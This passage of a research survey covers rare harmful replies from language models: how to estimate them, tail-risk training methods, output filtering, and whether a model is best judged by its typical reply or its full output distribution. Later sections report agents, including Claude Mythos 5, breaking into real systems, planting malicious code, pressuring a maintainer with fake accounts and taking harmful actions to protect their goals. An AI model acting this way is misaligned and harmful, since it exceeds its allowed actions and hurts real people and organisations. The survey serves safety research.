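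These forecasts have two sources of randomness, the choice of prompt and the model's reply. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, remove the second by using greedy decoding, so each prompt either produces a chosen next token or doesn't. They estimate how often a random prompt produces that token. A service that uses greedy decoding faces this kind of risk, because the outcome depends on the prompts users send.

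Their models had only one to four layers, and their prompts were random tokens, such as computer code or English words in no sensible order. They chose target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and checked the true probabilities using about 4.3 billion random prompts. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would rarely produce the target.

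One approach, importance sampling over prompts, searches for prompts that produce the target and then corrects the estimate for that search. The other records the model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, splits each record into two parts and recombines parts from different prompts, so it doesn't need to find a prompt that produces the target. If the two parts vary independently, 65,000 real records yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones, enough to estimate very rare outputs. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in the second approach because a search for bad prompts can fail when those prompts are hardest to find.

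*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Jones and colleagues, has a similar gap. Its forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, but attackers change their prompts in response to what the model does. According to *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, the forecast usually predicts too much harm, which is the safer error, but it can predict too little when the test set misses a rare kind of prompt that often causes failures. If one prompt in 100,000 is in a language where the model's safety training barely works, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of containing none of them, in which case the ten highest values would not reveal that such prompts exist.

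## Training against rare harmful replies

If a model's probability of giving a harmful reply is too high, the developer has to retrain the model or change how it serves the model's replies. Common training objectives depend on averages, so they have little effect on harm that is already rare. Some researchers have therefore designed objectives that focus on the worst outcomes.

### Average cost and tail cost

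Safe RLHF, a method that Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a reward model to score how helpful a reply is and a cost model to score how harmful it is. Training maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. Because the limit applies only to the average, very safe replies can offset very harmful ones.

Suppose safe replies have negative costs and harmful replies have positive ones. Every reply from model A has a cost of −1. Model B's replies have a cost of −2 in 99% of cases and 98 in the other 1%. The averages are equal, so any limit on the average cost either allows both models or rules out both.

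| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | −1 | −1 |
| Average of the worst 10% | −1 | 8 |
| Average of the worst 1% | −1 | 98 |

The last two rows show the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average cost of the worst α share of replies:

CVaR_α = (1/α) × ∫ *Q*(*q*) d*q*, from *q* = 1 − α to *q* = 1

Here *Q*(*q*) is the cost that a share *q* of the replies do not exceed. With α = 1, CVaR is the average cost of all replies, and smaller values of α restrict the average to replies with higher costs. Methods that use rewards instead of costs average the α share of replies with the lowest rewards.

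First-order stochastic dominance compares two models without choosing an α. The costs of one model, *C*₁, are stochastically smaller than those of another, *C*₂, if for every cost *t*

*P*(*C*₁ > *t*) ≤ *P*(*C*₂ > *t*)

In other words, the first model is no more likely than the second to exceed any given cost. Equivalently, *Q*₁(*q*) ≤ *Q*₂(*q*) for every *q*. Neither A nor B meets this condition relative to the other, since A's replies exceed a cost of −1.5 more often and B's exceed a cost of 0 more often. A model whose replies have a cost of 98 in only 0.5% of cases and −2 otherwise would have stochastically smaller costs than B. Its average cost would be lower, and its CVaR would be no higher at any α.

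### CVaR with a yes-or-no judge

When a judge scores harmful replies 1 and harmless replies 0, CVaR equals *H*/α, capped at 1, where *H* is the probability of a harmful reply.

| Harmful probability | Average cost | CVaR, worst 10% | CVaR, worst 1% | CVaR, worst 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 |

With such a judge, a limit on CVaR is just a stricter limit on the probability of a harmful reply. For example, if the worst 1% of replies must have an average cost of at most 0.01, then the probability of a harmful reply must be at most one in 10,000. CVaR adds more when costs are graded, because then safe replies outside the tail can't offset harmful ones.

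The formula also shows why α is hard to choose. If the harmful probability is well above α, a small improvement leaves CVaR at 1. Cutting harmful replies from 50% to 20%, for example, would still leave a CVaR of 1 for the worst 1%. If the harmful probability is below α, an improvement changes CVaR 1/α times as much as it changes the average. With α = 0.001, the training signal from a harmful probability of 10⁻⁴ is a thousand times stronger than under the average, provided that some harmful replies appear in training.

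### The worst prompts and the worst replies

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, apply CVaR to reinforcement learning by discarding the best replies. Their method samples a batch of prompts, generates a reply to each, and scores the replies with a reward model. At first it trains on the whole batch, so the model also learns from good replies. It then gradually drops the highest-scoring replies until only the worst α share remains.

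They tested the method on GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). The models had to continue film reviews positively or continue online text without toxicity. The scores below are averages over the hardest prompts in a test set of 5,000, and higher is better.

| Task | Model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Risk-averse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
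| Online comments (Jigsaw) | GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 |
| Film reviews | GPT-J | −1.51 | −1.11 |

The risk-averse version did better in every row, but the first comparison is noisy, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51 across three training runs, and the last rests on a single run. It also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive reviews, as GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 44.3 to 47.4. In one sample, the model was given a review that called a film awful and its plot stupid, and that broke off at "The acting". It continued "was fantastic and I loved", which scored well but contradicted the rest of the review.

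These results concern hard prompts more than rare replies. Suppose a batch has one reply to each of 1,000 prompts, of which 100 produce harmful replies half the time and 900 produce them once in 1,000 draws. About 98% of the harmful replies will come from the 100 hard prompts. Training on the worst replies in the batch will mostly fix those prompts and barely affect the rare failures on the other 900. The tail was also wide, with α ranging from 0.2 to 0.4 in the settings Chaudhary and colleagues compared.

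Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, instead define the tail separately for each prompt, which is closer to the distributional view. Their objective is the average, over prompts, of the CVaR of the replies to each prompt. They avoid sorting replies by using an equivalent formula. For a reward *R*,

CVaR_α = the maximum over η of η − (1/α) × average of max(η − *R*, 0)

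The best η is the reward that separates the worst fraction α of replies from the rest. A small extra network learns to predict this threshold for each prompt, and training penalises replies that score below it in proportion to their shortfall.

The operator sets α while the model is in use, and the same model handles every value. Another small network turns α into a mixture of five sets of adjustments to the model's attention layers. This added about 1% to the parameter count of Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters. Training used α values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the main tests used values in between. The scores below are from a task that penalises harmful replies, and higher is again better.

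| Pythia-70M | Worst 20% of replies | Worst 80% of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Trained only for the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Trained only for the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| One model with adjustable α | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The second and third rows are good evidence that the choice of objective affects the tail. The two models differ by only 0.4 on the broad average but by 2.9 on the worst 20% of replies. The case for an adjustable α is weaker on this task, because the model trained for the worst 10% did nearly as well as the adjustable model at every level. The trade-off was larger on film reviews, where a model trained for the worst 10% scored 0.79 on the broad average and the adjustable model scored 0.90, though the standard deviations were 0.20 or more.

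Liu and colleagues also ran the method on Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They acknowledge that there is no accepted rule for choosing α, and that an operator could misuse the setting to make a model less cautious.

### Constraining the whole cost distribution

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replace the limit on average cost with a constraint based on stochastic dominance. They compare the costs of the trained model with those of the reference model, quantile by quantile, and require

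∫ max(*Q*_ref(*q*) − *Q*_new(*q*), 0) d*q* ≥ κ

The constraint adds up the improvements across quantiles and requires the total to reach κ. Quantiles at which the new model is worse count as zero, so the constraint doesn't guarantee dominance. Suppose every reply from the reference model has a harm score of 0, while the new model's replies score −20 in 99% of cases and 100 in the other 1%. The total improvement is 19.8, which exceeds the κ of 10 used in the experiments, even though the worst 1% of replies are far more harmful than before.

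A weighted version can close this gap by counting the highest costs more heavily. If all the weight were on the worst 1%, the new model in the example would have a total of zero and fail. Chittepu and colleagues prove that meeting the weighted constraint lowers the corresponding tail measure by at least κ, minus any deterioration at other weighted quantiles. They report that this deterioration typically approaches zero by the end of training.

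They trained Qwen2.5-3B on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate human preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness, and compared several weightings with Safe RLHF. They used the cost model from training to classify replies as safe or unsafe, then used GPT-4o-mini to compare replies to HarmBench requests, which were not used in training.

| Training method | Safe replies, BeaverTails | Less harmful than Safe RLHF, HarmBench | More harmful than Safe RLHF, HarmBench | Helpfulness against Safe RLHF |
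|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 55% | 11.5% | 68.1% | Lower |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – | – |
| Dominance, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% | Similar |
| Dominance, CVaR weights | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% | Lower |
| Dominance, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% | Similar |

Equal weights brought no clear gain, so the benefit seems to come from giving more weight to the tail. The CVaR version had the highest share of safe replies and a better tail than Safe RLHF, but its average cost was higher, a trade-off that a tail objective allows. The exponential version, which increases the weight smoothly towards the worst costs, looks like the best compromise. Its advantage on HarmBench is modest, since about half the comparisons were ties.

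A model that gives unsafe replies to 3% or 4% of harmful prompts is still far less reliable than large services need. The experiments also pool costs over prompts and replies, as Chaudhary and colleagues do, so the results don't show how often the model fails on any one prompt.

### Making replies less varied

Scholten and colleagues take another approach for unlearning, making the model's replies to the relevant questions less varied so that sampling can't produce an answer that greedy decoding misses.

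They add a penalty on the entropy of the next-token distribution,

entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

averaged over the tokens of the answers that the model should forget. The penalty supplements an existing unlearning loss, which makes the unwanted answers less likely. A small bonus for entropy on other data keeps the model's ordinary replies varied.

The second remedy, applied during generation, averages the probability of the most likely token over the reply so far and sets the temperature to zero if this average is above 0.9. Before training with the entropy penalty, models' averages stayed well below that level, so the rule mostly affects questions on which training has made the model confident. Lowering the temperature for every prompt would also reduce leaks, but would make all replies less varied.

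As Scholten and colleagues increased the penalty on Phi-1.5, the variation in how much an answer leaked fell towards zero, while general usefulness changed little. When the model had to forget 10% of the invented authors, its usefulness score fell from 0.503 without the penalty to 0.492 at full strength. When it had to forget 5%, the score fell further, from 0.503 to 0.469.

These remedies were tested only on unlearning, and applying them to harmful requests could be dangerous. Entropy measures how concentrated the probability is, whatever the replies contain. In the earlier tree C, whose most likely opening complies, an entropy penalty alone would push all the probability onto that opening, raising compliance from 40% to 100%. In tree A, whose most likely opening refuses, the same penalty would cut compliance from 60% to zero. Setting the temperature to zero has a similar effect.

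The unlearning loss reduces this danger by making the unwanted answer less likely than another answer. A safety version would likewise need refusal training to make a harmless reply the most likely one before the entropy penalty took effect. If that worked, judging the model by its most likely reply would give nearly the same result on the affected prompts as judging it by its whole output distribution, as it would for a model that had collapsed onto a single refusal.

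### Leaks during later fine-tuning

Further training can make a model's safe output distribution unsafe. Booster, the defence that looked safe under greedy decoding but failed under sampling, acts only during the original safety training. Developers do the extra work once, but the method accounts for the effect of an attack one training step at a time.

If each step of harmful fine-tuning moves half a percentage point of probability from "Sorry" to "Sure", sixty steps produce the 30-point shift in the earlier example, where "Sorry" remained the most likely option.

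*The Safety Illusion of Greedy Decoding* proposes a defence that trains directly against this leak during the later fine-tuning, over all the steps of the attack. The paper reports that it consistently reduces harmfulness under sampling. Such a defence suits a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers. It can't protect an open-weight model, because an attacker who controls the training can leave the defence out.

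### Filtering replies without retraining

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to filter a model's replies without changing its weights. An automatic scorer rates each reply for harm, and the system serves only replies that score below a cut-off. The hard part is choosing the cut-off, because the scorer's ratings may not match people's judgments of what is harmful.

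Their method generates several replies to each of a set of calibration prompts, and people rate them. For each possible cut-off, it records the worst rating among the passing replies to each prompt, then computes an upper confidence bound on the CVaR of these ratings. It selects the most permissive cut-off at which the bound is below the target, provided the bound is also below the target at every stricter cut-off. When the system is in use, it samples replies until one passes.

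With enough calibration prompts, the CVaR of the served replies stays below the target with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. This holds for any language model and any scorer. A poor scorer leads to a stricter cut-off, so the system discards more replies.

Chen and colleagues tested the method with Llama 2 7B on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, generating 40 replies to each. They used 60% of the prompts for calibration and the rest for testing. To save money, they used a toxicity classifier in place of human raters, and deliberately biased versions of it as the scorer. CVaR stayed at or below the target for the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of outcomes, and the method discarded fewer replies when the scorer agreed more closely with the original classifier.

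The guarantee applies to the whole population of prompts, not to each prompt, and it can fail if the prompts change. How well filtering works depends on the prompt. Suppose a scorer rejects 90% of harmful replies and 5% of harmless ones. If 1% of the replies to a prompt are harmful, filtering reduces this to about 0.1% and takes 1.06 draws on average. If 90% are harmful, 49% of the served replies are still harmful, and filtering takes 5.4 draws on average.

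### Finding rare replies to learn from

A filter can reject a new kind of harmful reply if the scorer detects it. CVaR and dominance training use replies that the model has already produced. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* samples two replies per prompt. If each reply has a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful, about 99.98% of these pairs contain no harmful reply, and weighting the tail differently cannot add one.

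More sampling quickly requires a lot of compute. To get ten replies on average from the worst 0.01% for a single prompt, training would have to sample 100,000 replies and discard nearly all of them. The estimates also become noisier. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, the bound on the squared error of each training update grows as 1/α². Going from α = 0.1, the smallest value used in training, to α = 0.0001 would make that bound a million times larger.

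*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) addresses this waste by sampling low-reward replies more often than the model would normally produce them, which gives training more updates from rare failures. This suits CVaR, whose training signal is an average over the tail, because replies drawn directly from the tail can all be used. For an objective based on average cost, correcting for the extra sampling would make the updates less noisy, but they would still be small on average.

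A less safe copy of the model, like those that Angell and colleagues use for measurement, could also supply harmful replies for training. But those replies might not include kinds of harm that the copy rarely writes. The model being trained also changes with every update, so the copy may gradually stop resembling it.

The entropy penalty uses the full list of next-token probabilities, so a token with a probability of one in 10,000 affects the penalty even if no sample contains it. But the penalty is computed only at token positions in the training answers, and its effect on a token shrinks as the token becomes rarer.

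### The cost in helpfulness

The easiest way to improve the tail is to refuse more often. Chen and colleagues count a refusal as zero harm, so a system that refused every request would meet any target. They call this outcome undesirable and measure how many extra draws their method needs. Chittepu and colleagues measure helpfulness with a reward model, and the version with the highest share of safe replies lost some helpfulness. The film-review task rewards positive text, so it can't show whether a risk-averse assistant would refuse ordinary questions.

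None of the main experiments with the four tail-risk methods measures refusals of harmless requests, yet these could easily outweigh the reduction in harmful replies. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and training cuts the probability of a harmful reply to those requests from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. In a million requests, this prevents about 0.1 harmful replies. If the same training makes the model refuse another 1% of harmless requests, it adds about 10,000 needless refusals, or 100,000 for every harmful reply it prevents.

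## Which view fits which harm

Refusing 100,000 harmless requests to prevent one harmful reply might be reasonable if that reply would help someone attack a hospital, but not if it would be a tasteless joke. The choice between the two views of safety also depends on the harm, because each relies on assumptions that hold for only some harms.

### The argument for the distributional view

A chat service samples a very large number of replies at random, and a single bad reply can cause some harms. For those harms, a safe model must give bad replies a probability so low that even one is unlikely across all the replies the service samples.

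Greedy decoding or very tight truncation removes the randomness of sampling, but users still word their requests differently, and the model may answer some wordings every time.

Exposure may also be low. Suppose 50 people a year ask how to make a certain poison, and the probability of a harmful reply is one in 1,000. The service should expect one harmful reply every 20 years. But if it receives 100,000 different requests with that same probability, each made 50 times a year, it should expect 5,000 harmful replies a year. Someone who wants to cause harm can also raise the exposure by sending the same request 10,000 times.

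The blog post *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* warns that people often conflate different reasons for assuming the worst. Two such reasons apply to rare harmful replies. Ordinary users of a large service will eventually get one by accident, while an attacker will look for one on purpose. Limiting repeated requests slows the attacker but doesn't prevent the accidents.

The claim that one harmful reply is enough is the easiest to dispute, because many harms take a long series of correct steps. If a plan needs 20 harmful replies, each with a one in 1,000 chance, the chance of getting all 20 on the first try is 10⁻⁶⁰. But a wrongdoer who can recognise a good answer can repeat each step until it works, which takes about 20,000 attempts on average. The objection is therefore strongest when mistakes are hard to spot, as in a laboratory procedure that fails for no obvious reason, or when the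 wrongdoer needs an assistant that works reliably every day. It is not yet known whether rare replies help wrongdoers in practice.

A model that works as an agent, running programs and sending messages, can do damage even when no person is misusing it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

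This attack took many steps, and some failed. When the model couldn't pay for the phone number it needed to register an email address, it found a free email provider. A long chain of steps offers less protection against an agent that can work around failures.

### The argument for the modal view

The best argument for the modal view is that most users see only a model's typical behaviour. The most likely reply also shows what training taught the model to do, whereas a rare reply may be an accident of sampling. Reducing the remaining probability of harmful replies also makes the model refuse more harmless requests.

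Researchers seldom make this argument in full, but some rely on parts of it. Some attack methods search for a prompt that defeats a model's safety training, then check it with a single greedy reply. Wu and Hilton's work on rare outputs also assumes deterministic replies. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* recommends sampling but also presents the opposing case, that imperfect tests have not stopped progress in machine learning. Image generation improved rapidly despite flawed measures of quality, and even small tests can reveal large effects. This case supports using quick tests to compare methods, but a quick test would not detect a fall in the probability of a harmful reply from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000.

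When a model has a one in 1,000 chance of giving a harmful reply, most users see its typical, harmless behaviour. But the person who receives a harmful reply is often not the person it hurts. If a model refuses 999 users who ask for a fraudulent email and writes one for another user, that email can still harm the person it is sent to.

Typical behaviour matters most when no single reply can do much damage. In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care only about a system's average behaviour over a long period, and can retrain it before its mistakes add up to anything irreversible. He proposes that the total loss over *T* decisions, compared with a well-aligned system, should grow no faster than

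ρ × *k* × √*T*

where ρ is the most that one decision can cost and *k* is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining can take account of a mistake. With 10,000 times as many decisions, the limit on the total loss is only 100 times higher, so the limit on the average loss per decision is 100 times lower. The limit is useful only if ρ × *k* is small compared with everything at stake. Standard results give such a limit for simple learning problems, and Christiano expects something similar for neural networks but can't prove it.

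An occasional rude reply is low stakes, unlike an attack on a hospital. Christiano says that even a low-stakes situation could deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people don't understand.

Even when the stakes are low, the average harm depends on the whole distribution. A model that is rude in 40% of its replies is polite in most of them, but users still get a lot of rudeness. Judging a model by its most likely reply is a good shortcut only when the probability of a harmful reply is small.

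Some experimental evidence supports the claim that the top reply shows what the model was taught. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) gave the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 252 conflicts in which it could protect a goal only by doing harm. The model chose between two labels, one for the harmful action and one for refusing, and then acted by calling a software tool. It took the harmful action about 98% of the time when the researchers inserted the harmful label themselves, and about 3% of the time when they inserted the refusing label.

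The choice of label nearly settled the action, but predicting how often the model would do harm required the label's probability. If *w* is the probability of the harmful label, then

probability of harmful action ≈ 0.034 + 0.947 × *w*

With *w* = 0.4, the model's top choice is to refuse, but the formula predicts a harmful action 41% of the time.

The most common choice also depended on the form of the answer. Jaipersaud and Creager rewrote 94 of the conflicts as short fictional scenarios. The average probability of harm was 37.5% when the model picked a label, 47.8% when it described its next action in a sentence, and 73.8% when it had to call a tool. A tester who used only labels would conclude that the model usually refuses, even though it usually chose the harmful action when it had to call a tool.

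A model's answer to a direct question can also be misleading. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a simulated replay of an attack by Mythos 5, the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people.

The increase in needless refusals is the strongest part of the argument. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* calls the trade-off between safety and needless refusals well documented, and says that too few proposed defences report both. But this trade-off is a reason to set a looser threshold for milder harms. A developer who looked only at the most likely reply could not tell whether a given reduction in harm was worth the added refusals.

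### Two models with the same average

Suppose a test has 1,000 harmful requests. Model A always answers one of them and always refuses the other 999. Model B answers each request once in 1,000 tries on average. If users make all the requests equally often, both models give harmful replies 0.1% of the time.

| Test or setting | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy reply per request | 1 harmful reply | No harmful replies |
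| One sampled reply per request | 1 harmful reply | 1 on average, but none in 37% of tests |
| 10,000 sampled replies per request | 1 request gets a harmful reply | Nearly always, all 1,000 requests do |
| Average harmful probability at temperature 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Average harmful probability with a majority vote of three replies | 0.1% | 0.0003% |

Greedy testing can't find B's fault, and it finds A's only if the test includes the request that A answers. A tester who picked 313 of the requests at random would have a 69% chance of missing that request. B's fault can turn up on any request, but only when replies are sampled. A tester who keeps drawing requests at random and samples one reply to each needs about 3,000 draws to have a 95% chance of finding a fault in either model.

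The fault is much easier to confirm with A, because running the same request again gives another harmful reply. With B, another 100 runs have only a 9.5% chance of producing a second harmful reply, so a developer might reasonably dismiss the first as a mistake by the judge.

A's fault is also easier to repair through training. The developer can fine-tune the model on a refusal of that one request, though the model may still answer other wordings. B rarely produces a harmful reply to train on, but two changes to how the service picks replies can help, though neither would affect A. If each kind of reply has a single opening token that determines what follows, a temperature of 0.5 cuts B's probability of a harmful reply to about one in a million. Alternatively, the service could draw three replies and refuse unless at least two comply, which cuts it to about three in a million.

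Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, draw a similar distinction between consistent and inconsistent failures. They split a model's error into squared bias, which measures how far its average behaviour is from the target, and variance, which measures how much its behaviour changes between tries. If a harmful reply counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0, the average squared error on a request with harmful probability *H* is

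*H* = *H*² + *H*(1 − *H*)

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. On the one request that A answers, *H* is 1, so all the error is bias. For B, *H* is 0.001, so variance accounts for 99.9% of the error.

Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each of a set of science questions. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. They consider averaging impractical for agents, whose actions, such as sending an email, often can't be undone. A chat service, by contrast, can compare three draft emails before showing one to the user.

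Which model is easier to misuse depends on what the wrongdoer wants. Someone who wants the one harmful thing A provides gets it on the first attempt and can tell others how, but A gives nothing to anyone who wants something else. If the one request it answers is for an insulting limerick, A is nearly harmless. B can help with any request, including the most dangerous one, and 693 attempts give an even chance of success. A program can make those attempts, and a reply that isn't a refusal is easy to spot. However, *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* points out that providers could more easily detect someone who keeps sending nearly identical prompts.

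Real models show both patterns. In the experiment with labels, Jaipersaud and Creager found harmful-action rates near 0% or 100% for 197 of the 252 conflicts, which resembles A. The attacks by Mythos 5 also fit this pattern. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only seven runs with incidents of this severity, mainly because the circumstances that led to them were rare. In a replication of those circumstances, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

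Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses context-dependent misalignment separately from pervasive misalignment. It lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

Other evidence favours B. Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, and found that variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer in nearly every sample. Most of the tasks tested ability, so the results are only indirect evidence about harmful requests. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so a model can resemble B on one wording and A on another.

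### What "the model refuses" means

A model that samples its replies has a propensity to refuse a request, meaning that it tends to refuse at a certain rate. Sugar, by contrast, has a fixed disposition to dissolve in water, so the same conditions always give the same result. Model B refuses this request in 999 replies out of 1,000, so saying only that it "refuses this request" leaves out the one reply that isn't a refusal, which is the one that matters on the distributional view.

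Even the usual behaviour can be hard to infer from a single run. In one incident that Anthropic investigated, an internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts, identified the systems as real, and stopped. When the researchers reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck rather than from a disposition to stop once it identifies systems as real.

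*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a dialogue model as holding many possible characters at once, each with some probability, and narrowing them down as the conversation proceeds. The paper compares this to a game of 20 questions in which the model has to think of an object. A person would pick an object and stick to it, while the model only produces answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits its earlier answers.

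On this account, a model that receives a harmful request has not yet settled on a character who refuses or one who complies. Shanahan and colleagues deny that the underlying model has a "true authentic voice", so neither a harmful reply nor a refusal reveals one. Their paper concerns models before safety training, and that training makes the refusing character much more likely. But the experiment with inserted labels suggests that something similar happens in a safety-trained model, since either label could come first and whichever did nearly determined what followed.

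Shanahan has kept this picture in later essays. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) contrasts it with the stable self that people assume in one another, and *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) describes a distribution over possible characters.

As one exception, Shanahan and colleagues note that a model could commit to an object by recording it in hidden notes. A model that reasons before it answers can likewise decide in its reasoning whether to comply. Much of the randomness then lies in which decision it reaches, so a tester has to sample the reasoning as well as the answer. Angell and colleagues describe how their method could do this by treating the reasoning and answer as one sample and judging only the answer, but they tested only models that don't reason first.

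A propensity can still be a stable property of a model. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines propensities as systematic tendencies and reports that estimates from one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others. It warns that a single overall rate depends on the mix of situations in the test. If the request that A answers made up 1% of the test instead of 0.1%, A's rate of harmful replies would rise tenfold while B's stayed the same.

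To avoid this problem, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues place each model on a scale and estimate the range of positions that would let it succeed at each task. For example, someone can do badly at betting by being too cautious to take good bets or too reckless to turn down bad ones. Refusal could work the same way, with harmful requests setting a minimum level of caution and harmless ones a maximum. The study covered risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red or blue, and a tendency to answer questions beyond one's knowledge, but not refusal. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the approach to more traits.

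### Harmful actions as a rate over runs

Studies of agents often report harm as a share of runs, which treats it as a propensity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 36%) of a security test by the UK AI Security Institute. Judged by what it did in most runs, the model stayed within the limits of the test. But in the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The institute says this caused no real-world harm.

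Jaipersaud and Creager show that a low rate of harm can have different causes. They placed Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in three simulated email accounts with the same 94 conflicts in each. They ran each conflict 20 times, for a total of 1,880 runs per account. The model could take the harmful action, refuse and lose its goal, or do neither.

| What the model had to work out | Runs that ended in the harmful action |
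|---|---|
| Nothing, because the prompt said that only the harmful action would protect the goal | 45.3% |
| Which action would protect the goal | 25.4% |
| The same, after finding the relevant emails | 2.8% |

The last figure looks reassuring, but 84% of those runs ended without either the harmful action or a refusal. Jaipersaud and Creager therefore split the rate into two parts:

rate of harmful action = share of runs that settle the conflict × share of those that settle it by doing harm

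The model settled the conflict in about 16% of the runs, and in roughly one in six of these it did so by doing harm. If a more capable agent settled every conflict, and the same share of them by doing harm, it would do harm in about 17% of runs. That share might differ, because the conflicts the model settled may not be typical. An author who checked 30 of these runs agreed with the judge on only 25, so the exact shares are also uncertain.

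The judge classified each run by how it ended, so a run with an early harmful attempt counted as a refusal if the model later refused. This makes sense for learning which outcome the model settles on, but it would miss harm that a later refusal can't undo. Twenty runs per conflict are also too few to rule out rare harm in any one conflict.
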